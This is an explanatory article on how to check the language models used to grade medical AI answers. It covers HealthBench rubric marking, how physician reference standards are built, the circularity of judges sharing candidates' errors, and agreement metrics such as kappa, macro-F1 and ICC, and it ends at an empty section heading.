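# Checking the Language Models That Grade Medical AI

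## What a language-model evaluator does in medicine and why it needs checking

A language-model evaluator is a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, that grades the output of another AI system. In medicine, it scores a system's replies to patients, diagnoses or summaries of health records. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and the system under test the candidate model. Developers use the scores to compare candidates and to argue that one of them is safe or capable enough for some use. Many people already rely on such systems. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure of more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about their health. The evaluator can make mistakes too, so its scores deserve trust only where someone has shown that it grades roughly as competent physicians would.

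### Why free text needs a marker

A short program can mark a multiple-choice licensing-exam question by matching the chosen letter to the answer key. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, marked the multiple-choice part of a study this way and needed no evaluator for it. Free text is harder to mark because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis with no word in common, while "this is a heart attack" and "this is not a heart attack" differ by one word. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they misjudge both cases. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, describe a comparison of two systems that write clinical notes. Human reviewers found far more contradictions about age, gender and body part in one system's notes, but the automatic metrics scored the two systems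 almost equally.

Multiple-choice questions would avoid the problem, but the options help the candidate. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models medical exam questions with and without the answer choices, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with them to 50.9% without. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a smaller drop across seven models, from 76.9% to 57.0%. Some of the fall may come from the marking, because Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide whether each free-text answer matched the key. A strict judge would lower the second figure even if the candidates did equally well. Even so, patients don't supply answer choices, so a test of what a system says to them has to use free text.

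Physicians can mark free text, but they are slow. In one project that Genovese and colleagues review, three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' records. In another, physicians took about ten minutes to grade a summary, while the language-model evaluator took 22 seconds. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used a language model for the 41,180 marking decisions in *Does the Citation Matter?*, which tested the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. At one minute per decision, a physician would have needed 686 hours, and the same again for the next version of the system.

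### One answer, marked step by step

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had pressure in the middle of his chest for forty minutes, that it spreads into his left arm, and that he is sweating. He asks whether he can take an antacid and see how he feels in the morning.

The candidate model replies that this could be a heart attack, and that he should call an ambulance now and chew an aspirin while he waits. It adds that he can also take the antacid, and that he can cancel the ambulance if the pain goes away.

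Physicians have already written a rubric for the case, a list of four criteria with points attached. Three describe things a good reply contains. The fourth describes something harmful, and a reply that meets it loses points. The evaluator judges one criterion at a time. It receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion, and returns "met" or "not met".

| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Counted |
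|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services at once | +10 | Met | +10 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +5 | Met | +5 |
| Tells him to check for aspirin allergy or bleeding problems first | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| Says he can call off emergency help if the pain eases | −8 | Met | −8 |

An ordinary program adds up the points and calculates the score. The answer earned 7 of a possible 20 points, or 35%.

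Now suppose the evaluator gets the first three criteria right but overlooks the last sentence of the reply. The total becomes 15 out of 20, or 75%. This one wrong verdict more than doubles the score and hides the most dangerous sentence in the answer. One error changes the score less when the rubric is longer (the median question in Agnoli and colleagues' test had 12 criteria), but an evaluator that regularly misses one kind of harm will miss it across the whole test.

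### Three formats

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three common evaluation formats. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two answers to the same case. In direct scoring, it rates one answer on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5. In rubric marking, the newest of the three, it gives one answer a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion.

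Pairwise comparison is the least demanding method because the evaluator only has to rank the answers. But one answer wins even when both are dangerous. The chest-pain reply would rightly beat one that told the man to wait until morning, and the result would not show the advice about cancelling the ambulance. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ten candidates make 45 pairs for every case, or 90 comparisons if the evaluator judges each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer shown.

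In direct scoring, the evaluator has to decide what matters in a case of chest pain, how heavily to weigh a missing allergy warning against correct advice to call an ambulance, and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. With a rubric, the physicians who write it make most of these decisions, but anything they leave out doesn't affect the score. If the candidate had told the man to chew ten aspirins, its answer would still have scored 35% on the four criteria above.

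### HealthBench

The standard example of rubric marking in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and, by Pombal and colleagues' count, 48,562 distinct criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, which are worth between −10 and +10 points each. In two that Agnoli and colleagues quote, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in their selection were negative. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, answering under uncertainty and asking for missing context.

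Scoring follows the chest-pain example:

score = (points of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

The evaluator does not receive the points. A later version, HealthBench Professional, applies the same method to 525 cases built from clinicians' own queries, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its scores adjusted for answer length, because longer answers can bias automated marking.

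OpenAI's original grader for HealthBench was its own model GPT-4.1, and the benchmark came with physician judgements for checking it. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 186 physicians made 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these judgements. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well by calling everything met. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

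That check is much larger than most evaluators get, but the physicians' judgements cover only 34 general criteria, which recur across many conversations. Tens of thousands of other criteria each apply to a single case, and the grader's accuracy on those is extrapolated. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians split on 22.5% of the items, so matching physicians as well as they match each other is a modest standard.

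### Who uses evaluators, and who has checked them

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the practice, a scoping analysis of 134 studies published up to February 2026. Seven date from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

Of the 134 studies, 54 concern clinical decision support, mostly diagnosis, screening and mental health. Another 28 concern clinical text such as notes and discharge summaries, 24 medical knowledge and question answering, and 22 communication with patients or the training of professionals. Only eight concern treatment and five clinical safety, although a wrong verdict could do the most damage in these two areas. OpenAI's models serve as judges in 90 studies, Google's in 35, Anthropic's in 27, Meta's in 25 and Alibaba's in 24. The most common judge is GPT-4o, used in 34 studies.

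Evidence that these judges mark correctly is thinner. Li, Li and colleagues compare three measures of alignment with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, so the table covers fewer than 36 of the 134. Others used different measures, such as accuracy or F1. The medians describe only the studies that checked and published a figure, and the figures vary greatly with the test. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when researchers had altered them. The lower kappa matters more because the purpose of an evaluator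 is to catch wrong answers.

A second review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), examined 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts. In the other 36, the median number of experts was three, and the experts ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of practice. Of all 49 studies, 36 reported no test for bias.

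### The circularity problem

An evaluator's mistakes would be fairly harmless if they fell evenly on every candidate. Let *a* be the share of a candidate's answers that are right, *m* the share of right answers the evaluator rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The measured score is then

*s* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

If *m* and *f* are the same for all candidates and add up to less than 1, the scores are inaccurate but the ranking is still correct. Circularity makes *f* differ between candidates. When the evaluator and a candidate have the same gap in medical knowledge, the evaluator accepts the candidate's wrong answer because it would have given the same one, and this raises *f* for that candidate.

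In an invented example where *m* is zero, candidate A is right 70% of the time and candidate B is right 80% of the time. The evaluator shares half of A's errors (*f* = 0.5) and a tenth of B's (*f* = 0.1), so A scores 85% and B scores 82%, even though B is more accurate. Running the evaluator again won't help, since it will probably make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) observed the effect on HELM, a general collection of benchmarks, by marking models against another model's answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. This is the extreme case, in which the judge has no answer key except its own answers. The effect differs from self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to favour its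 own model's answers beyond their merits, because two models with the same gap will confirm each other's errors even if neither favours its own answers.

Using an evaluator from another company, the remedy Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend, probably helps less than one would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of judges, called decision models, tended to make errors on the same items. Checking a model for self-contradiction can also miss shared errors. A model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error produces no contradiction.

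Afrasyab notes that agreement within a panel of evaluators shows reliability but doesn't establish validity. The study used 50 HealthBench conversations with half of the user's last message deleted. Four candidate models replied, and evaluators from four providers judged whether each reply dealt properly with the missing information. On a sample of 50 replies, the evaluators approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Because the second clinician's rate falls within the evaluators' range, the sample can't establish how lenient the evaluators are. But the comparison has to include people, because the evaluators' votes alone would not have revealed the first clinician's stricter reading.

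Li, Akhtar and colleagues write that standard agreement metrics cannot distinguish accurate evaluation from "shared ignorance". This is true of agreement among models, but agreement with physicians can distinguish the two if the physicians don't share the models' gap in knowledge and the sample includes cases that expose it. A sample of easy cases would miss an error the models share and still produce an excellent kappa.

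### If it can judge, why not let it practise?

Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, objects to any use of language models to grade medical answers because the practice is circular. The paper argues that a judge of medical answers needs medical competence, which someone must then evaluate, and that a model with that competence would be better used for the medical task itself. Kocaman works for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language models, and the paper reports that physicians preferred one of the company's own models to GPT-4o on several measures. The argument doesn't depend on that result, and it is a serious objection to direct scoring, where the evaluator must rely entirely on its own medical knowledge.

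It is weaker against rubric marking. A model has to recognise a possible heart attack in a message about antacids to write the chest-pain reply, but to mark the first criterion it only has to check whether the reply tells the man to call emergency services. A careful reader with no medical training could do that. Similarly, in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors rated a model's answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant documents in front of them. The paper says this was feasible without specialised legal expertise, and the raters' kappa was 0.88. This measures their agreement with each other, not with lawyers, but it suggests that a written key can replace a good deal of expertise.

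There is also a practical answer to Kocaman. Put the best evaluator to work as the clinician, and somebody still has to mark it.

An evaluator that grades against an answer key still depends on medical knowledge, but much of that knowledge now has to be in the key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, evaluators without a reference answer tend to pass wrong answers, while those that rely on references alone miss whatever the references leave out. Omissions are particularly hard to spot without a list of what the answer should contain. In a study that Genovese and colleagues review, five language models graded answers to patients' questions without such a list for each case. Their judgments of whether an answer had left out something important matched the clinicians' label only 68% of the time on average, and one model's matched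 only 13% of the time.

So the objection still partly holds, depending on how each criterion is worded. To check "Tells him to call emergency services at once", the evaluator has to do little more than read the response. But it has to judge the urgency itself to check "Gives advice appropriate to the urgency of the symptoms", so any gap in medical knowledge it shares with the candidate can affect the grade.

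## Building the physician reference standard

Testing whether an evaluator grades as physicians would requires physicians to grade the same answers. Their grades are the reference standard, and several choices in building it affect how well the evaluator appears to perform. Researchers have no settled method for building it. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged medical language models. The panels generally had five members or fewer, most often from a single specialty, and the researchers running the studies commonly wrote their own scoring rules.

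### Which answers to include

Most answers in a random sample from a good candidate are good, so an evaluator can score well by approving nearly everything. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 77% of HealthBench's physician verdicts are "met", so an evaluator that always returned "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

Dangerous answers matter most, but a random sample may contain hardly any. If they make up 2% of all answers, a sample of 500 will have about ten. An evaluator that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 100 dangerous answers and no misses, that limit falls to 3%. Whoever builds the reference standard should therefore seek out dangerous answers or write some.

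Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, found an easy way to collect wrong answers. Five language models answered 26,598 German exam-style questions, and the researchers chose 3,800 for physicians to mark. They drew 80% of these from questions where no model had reproduced the official answer word for word. The best model answered 59% of those questions correctly, compared with 93% of the rest.

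Another option is to sample by type of error, as in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), which tested answers to questions about health records. The automated judge matched the physicians' consensus for every correct answer, but for only 83% of omissions and 73% of hallucinations (invented facts). A sample made up mostly of correct answers would have hidden the lower agreement on errors.

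An enriched sample's overall error rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. If an evaluator is wrong on 20% of dangerous answers and 5% of the others, it is wrong on 12.5% of a sample in which half the answers are dangerous, but on only 5.3% when 2% are dangerous, as they might be in ordinary use. Reporting the error rate for each group separately, along with how common that group is in practice, solves this problem.

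### How many physicians, and which ones

Studies often assign two physicians to each item, which produces a tie whenever they disagree. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority.

Philipp and colleagues divided their physicians' time instead. All ten physicians marked a core of 200 questions, which showed in detail how much physicians vary. Two physicians marked each of the other 3,600, and a tenth physician marked the questions on which those two reached no majority. The extra votes settled 2,537 of 2,770 unresolved answers, and only 2.0% of all answers were left without a consensus.

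Findings outside medicine are mixed on whether to spend money on more items or on more ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings each on half as many documents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters rose once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another. Either way, a medical reference standard needs several ratings on at least some items, because disagreement among physicians can't be measured with only one rating per item.

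That disagreement supplies the human baseline, which is how well one physician agrees with others on the same items. The baseline varies a great deal with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 physician scores from seven published studies. Physicians agreed with each other on 67% of the answers to one set of diagnostic cases and on 95% of the answers about patient management. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% of the time on a task where physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time, and 84% of the time on the management task. The 84% is the worse result because it is 11 points below the baseline for its task, while the 82% is 5 points above.

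Buckley and colleagues also ask whether the physicians who set the standard should be average or expert, generalists or subspecialists, and from academic or community hospitals. All 9,217 scores in their own collection came from only 11 physicians. The panel should resemble the people whose judgement the evaluator will replace, and the report should describe the panel's members.

### What the physicians can see

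A physician who knows that a well-known model wrote a reply may mark it differently, so physicians shouldn't see the author's name. Hiding the evaluator's verdict is even more important. An unsure physician who sees "met" on the screen may go along with it, and if that verdict is wrong, the mistake becomes part of the standard and counts as agreement. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, the reviewers saw neither the model's identity nor the judge's verdict. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, hid the source of each summary and shuffled the order in which experts saw them.

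Official answers can influence graders too. The physicians in the German study could see the official answer, which makes grading easier but can carry any mistake in it into their grades. They graded the items without discussing them, which matters because two physicians who decide together provide only one judgment for measuring disagreement.

### Settling disputes, or keeping them

Most projects reduce the physicians' votes to one label by majority, by an extra vote or by discussion. That label can look more certain than it is. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked a committee of three senior cardiologists to sort 30 invented patients into risk categories. The cardiologists agreed on 27 patients and settled the other three by discussion. Eight other clinicians, mostly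 family doctors and internists, then sorted the same patients and agreed only moderately with the committee (the weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more, was 0.52). A reader who saw only how often the cardiologists agreed would expect the other clinicians to match the committee's labels much more closely.

A single label also hides cases where either verdict is reasonable. Suppose the reply to the man with chest pain tells him to call an ambulance if the pain hasn't gone in five minutes. A physician may think it could reasonably pass or fail the criterion "Tells him to call emergency services at once", but the form accepts only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. In its test on toxic online comments, the usual method picked a judge that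 performed 34% worse than the one the paper's method picked. Nobody has shown that the loss would be as large in medicine, but medical criteria can be just as ambiguous.

When all the votes are kept, counting the evaluator as right if it matches any expert lets even random guessing score well. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four experts compared 246 pairs of summaries and chose the first, the second or a tie. All four agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs, while GPT-4 matched at least one expert on 83%. When the experts disagreed, a random choice among the three options would match at least one of them at least two thirds of the time. Over the whole set, guessing would score at least 60%.

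The safest approach is to store every vote and derive a single label only where a calculation needs one. The form should also let physicians abstain, so that they don't have to guess. In the German study, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

### A worked example from Japan

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine and built a reference standard for choosing an evaluator. For each consultation, they took one reply from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6. Two physicians who had not adapted that case marked every criterion as met or not met. The researchers dropped two cases with mismatched text, leaving 77 consultations and 997 verdicts, of which 48.2% were "met". The project, including the adaptation, had a budget of about 80 physician-hours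 and cost roughly 860,000 yen in physicians' fees.

The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria whose wording was the same for both, with a kappa of 0.512. Their disagreements added up within a case, so their scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where full marks are 1. A group of authors centred on the physicians then adjudicated the roughly 220 disputed criteria and those whose wording had changed.

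Before comparing evaluators, the researchers set the reference line at the level of agreement between two physicians, which was a balanced F1 of 0.756 (the same measure as HealthBench's macro-F1). All nine evaluator configurations scored higher, from 0.795 to 0.851.

This doesn't show that the evaluators grade better than physicians. The researchers compared each evaluator with the adjudicated labels but each physician with one other physician, whose labels still contained slips that adjudication would have removed. Against the adjudicated labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any evaluator. Those scores are inflated because the physicians' own votes helped decide the labels. A fair baseline probably lies between 0.756 and the high 0.80s, so it's unclear whether the evaluators or the physicians grade better. Hisada and colleagues also point out that their physicians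 were suggesting changes to the criteria while they marked, so a new panel might have read the finished criteria differently.

The ten-physician core in the German study allows a fairer comparison between evaluators and physicians. Philipp and colleagues took out one physician at a time, formed a consensus from the other nine, and measured how well the missing physician agreed with it. The average kappa was 0.709, compared with 0.612 for pairs of individual physicians. The best evaluator reached 0.694 when compared with the consensus of all ten. Two of the nine evaluators would appear to outperform a physician if judged by the pairwise figure, but none exceeds the 0.709 that physicians averaged on nearly the same test.

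### Where physicians disagree

HealthBench has the most evidence on what lies behind such disputes. To explain why physicians disputed 22.5% of its 29,511 cases (a case is one criterion applied to one answer), Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model to all 60,896 judgements. The model divides the variation in the verdicts among three sources:

| Source | Share of variation | What it captures |
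|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Strict and lenient graders account for little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion affects whether an answer passes, but explains just 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Medical specialty, HealthBench's own themes, the length of the answer and the wording of the criteria did not predict disputes well. The best prediction from such surface features scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

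The quality of the answer mattered more. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over middling ones. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half, a group that includes middling answers as well as bad ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the researchers measured quality from the same verdicts, and a pass rate near 50% leaves more room for disagreement. When they left each case out of its own quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation.

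Missing information had a similar effect. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations, covering 8,526 cases, by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% of cases where the user had left something out or put it ambiguously. The odds of disagreement in this last group were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

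The 81.8% residual is easy to misread. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgement, but their model has no term for the individual case. The residual therefore includes differences that physicians agree about, as when one reply tells the man to call an ambulance and another doesn't. Their figures allow a rough correction. The variance of the verdicts within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree on it:

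0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11

The total variance is 0.18. So disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between the cases for about 40%.

The residual also cannot separate a physician's settled opinion from a passing one. No physician marked the same case twice, so one who always reads a criterion strictly looks the same as one who was tired that afternoon. A physician's own judgments may vary a lot over time. In a pathology study cited in the paper, pathologists who looked again at a breast biopsy with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Anyone building a reference standard can measure this variation by having each physician mark some items again a few weeks later.

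### The agreement ceiling

When two physicians split, an evaluator can agree with only one of them. If every HealthBench case had exactly two graders, the highest possible agreement with their individual verdicts would be

1 − 0.225 ÷ 2 = 0.89

Two physicians agree about 78% of the time. To reach 89%, an evaluator would have to match every pair of physicians who agreed, including those who agreed by chance. An evaluator can therefore score above this 78% human baseline and still make many avoidable mistakes.

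Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench reflects this ceiling more than a weakness in the model. The ceiling explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. By the same reasoning, with 77% of verdicts "met" and 22.5% of cases split, the highest possible macro-F1 is about 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.68 for two physicians compared with each other, almost exactly what Agnoli and colleagues measured. GPT-4.1 therefore matches a physician about as well as another physician would, but its score is still well below the ceiling.

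The ceiling on a judge's agreement is higher when the reference is a consensus, because adjudication has already removed the splits. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, the judge agreed with the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of items, substantially more often than the physicians agreed with each other. It could not have reached that figure against individual votes if the physicians had disagreed as often as those in HealthBench, so agreement figures are comparable only when their labels were made in the same way.

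### When the reference is wrong

Labels can also be simply wrong. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether a model can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the patient's details and ordinary programs to calculate the scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the 1,047 labels in its test set.

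The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, check each label and how GPT-4 and the programs had produced it. It flagged 26.6% as likely errors. The same model then recalculated every score five times without seeing the original label. The researchers kept the results where the runs agreed closely enough, and these new labels implied that at least 27% of the originals were wrong or impossible to calculate. One program counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice. One label included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

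Finally, three physicians answered 50 of the most disputed items without seeing either label. Their answers matched the original label on 10 items and the new one on 37. The researchers had picked these items because the labels conflicted, so the original benchmark's overall accuracy is much higher than 20%. But the new labels also differed from the physicians' answers on 13 items. Only one physician answered each item, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

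Errors this common in the labels limit how well an accurate system can score. Of the 887 items with a new label, 286 conflicted with the original, so a system that always gave the new answer would score about 68% against the old labels. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, close to that limit, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. An evaluator's correct verdicts also count as errors when the reference is wrong.

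Rubric criteria can be wrong even when physicians agree perfectly on how to apply them. Hisada and colleagues traced over a third of the problems they corrected to the original HealthBench criteria. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion deducted 10 points for advising the woman to skip or split doses of her antidepressant without first consulting her psychiatrist. Another gave 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses if she felt increasingly tired, so an answer could gain and lose points for the same advice.

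Ye and colleagues used their physicians' time well by sending them the items where two sets of labels conflicted most. The same method works on a physician reference standard, if a physician who can't see either verdict reviews the items where the evaluator and the original physicians disagreed most. But it misses errors that the evaluator and the original physicians share, so the reviewing physician should also recheck a random sample of items on which they agreed.

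### No right answer, or too little information?

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed much more when information was missing, but practically no more when there was genuine medical uncertainty. Competent physicians may disagree because there is no correct verdict, but these figures mostly point to missing information instead. The physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment, so two who would treat a patient differently could still agree that a reply mentions that the evidence is mixed.

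The MedCalc-Bench audit includes disputes that one more sentence in the question would settle. Some notes follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't say on which day to calculate the score. Other questions don't say which edition of a guideline to use, so more than one answer is defensible. For example, a daily dose of 70 mg of methadone is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under an older rule from the US Centers for Disease Control, which multiplies the dose by 12, and to 329 mg under the current rule, which multiplies it by 4.7.

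Still, the tags for uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement on HealthBench. The true share could be larger, because the tags describe whole conversations, while a missing fact may affect only one criterion. But missing information can't explain all of the disagreement. Pathologists who examine the same slide have the same evidence, yet in another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, their agreement on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia. Tissue ranges continuously from clearly healthy to clearly diseased, and people draw the line in different places. The same happens when physicians must mark a criterion "met" or "not met" for a middling answer.

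Researchers can find out which kind of dispute they have by asking the two physicians what would change their verdicts. If the physicians name a missing fact or an unclear phrase, the researchers can supply the fact or rewrite the criterion and have other physicians mark the item again. If the physicians understand the case the same way and still disagree, the reference standard should include both verdicts, and researchers shouldn't mark the evaluator down for matching either one.

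## Measuring agreement between the evaluator and physicians

After physicians have marked a set of answers, the evaluator marks the same answers and researchers compare the verdicts. Some ways of summarising this comparison make a poor evaluator look good.

### Two evaluators, marked five ways

Suppose physicians pass 90 of 100 answers and fail 10. Evaluator A passes all 90 good answers, but it also passes 8 of the 10 bad ones.

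Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 92%, only two percentage points above the 90% that an evaluator would reach by passing every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with *p*ₑ, the agreement the two sides would reach by chance if each passed answers at its usual rate:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

The physicians pass 90% of answers and Evaluator A passes 98%, so

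*p*ₑ = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884

κ = (0.92 − 0.884) ÷ (1 − 0.884) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Macro F1 starts with a separate score for each verdict. If *M* is the number of answers to which both sides gave that verdict, and *D* is the number on which they disagreed, then

F1 = 2*M* ÷ (2*M* + *D*)

This gives 180 ÷ 188 = 0.96 for "pass" and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 for "fail". Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.65. An evaluator that passed everything would score 0.47, so a score near 0.5 does not indicate skill.

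Signed error is the evaluator's average score minus the physicians' average score. Evaluator A passes 98% of the answers and the physicians pass 90%, so its signed error is +8 percentage points, meaning it is too lenient. Lenient and harsh mistakes cancel out, so an evaluator can be wrong often and still have a signed error near zero.

For safety, the figure that matters most is also the simplest. Evaluator A caught 2 of the 10 bad answers, or 20%.

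Now take Evaluator B, which catches 9 of the 10 bad answers but also fails 22 of the good ones:

| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Macro F1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Signed error | +8 points | −21 points |
| Bad answers caught | 20% | 90% |
| Good answers passed | 100% | 76% |

A has much higher raw agreement than B, but their kappa and macro F1 scores are nearly the same. A would let four fifths of the dangerous answers through, while B's mistakes would mostly waste physicians' time on answers that were fine. No single summary figure separates these two kinds of mistake, so a report should include the last two rows of the table alongside whichever summary it uses.

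### Why kappas from different studies don't compare

Kappa changes with the mix of good and bad answers even when the evaluator stays the same. An evaluator that catches 80% of bad answers and passes 95% of good ones has a kappa of 0.75 if half the answers are bad, and 0.55 if only 5% are.

The same thing happens among physicians. In the German study, Philipp and colleagues found that physicians agreed with one another on 89% of verdicts about a weak model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 83% of verdicts about the larger Gemma 3 27B. Kappa was nevertheless lower for the weak model (0.62 against 0.66), because only 14% of its answers were right and two physicians would often have agreed by chance.

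Philipp and colleagues also report a variant called PABAK, which for two verdicts is 2*p*ₒ − 1. It doesn't change with the mix of verdicts, but only because it is raw agreement on a different scale. PABAK is 0.84 for Evaluator A and 0.54 for Evaluator B.

Raw agreement and kappa can also differ because researchers calculated them on different items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general, non-medical benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two answers or called a tie, the judges matched people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman, Rivera and Hughes attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they take to be about a third. But at that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the ties, because the raw figure leaves out every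 comparison that people called a tie. Researchers should calculate both figures on the same items.

### Scores on a scale

When the evaluator gives a score instead of a verdict, such as 1 to 5 for a summary's accuracy, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = *V*(answers) ÷ (*V*(answers) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest))

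*V*(raters) is the variation due to some raters being stricter overall than others, and *V*(rest) is the remaining disagreement. For pass-or-fail verdicts, counted as 1 and 0, the ICC is 0.31 for Evaluator A and 0.34 for Evaluator B, almost the same as kappa.

One version of the ICC leaves out *V*(raters). Suppose physicians give four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the evaluator gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The formula above gives 0.77. The version without *V*(raters) and an ordinary correlation both give 1, even though the evaluator scores every summary one point too high. The signed error of +1 shows this bias directly.

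The ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality. If disagreement between raters contributes a variance of 0.25 and differences in answer quality contribute 1, the ICC is 0.80. If differences in answer quality contribute only 0.25 and the disagreement stays the same, the ICC is 0.50. An ICC for the average of several raters is higher than for one rater. For example, an ICC of 0.50 for single raters becomes 0.75 for the average of three. A reader can't interpret the figure without knowing which version the researchers used and how much the answers varied.

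### Where to set the pass mark

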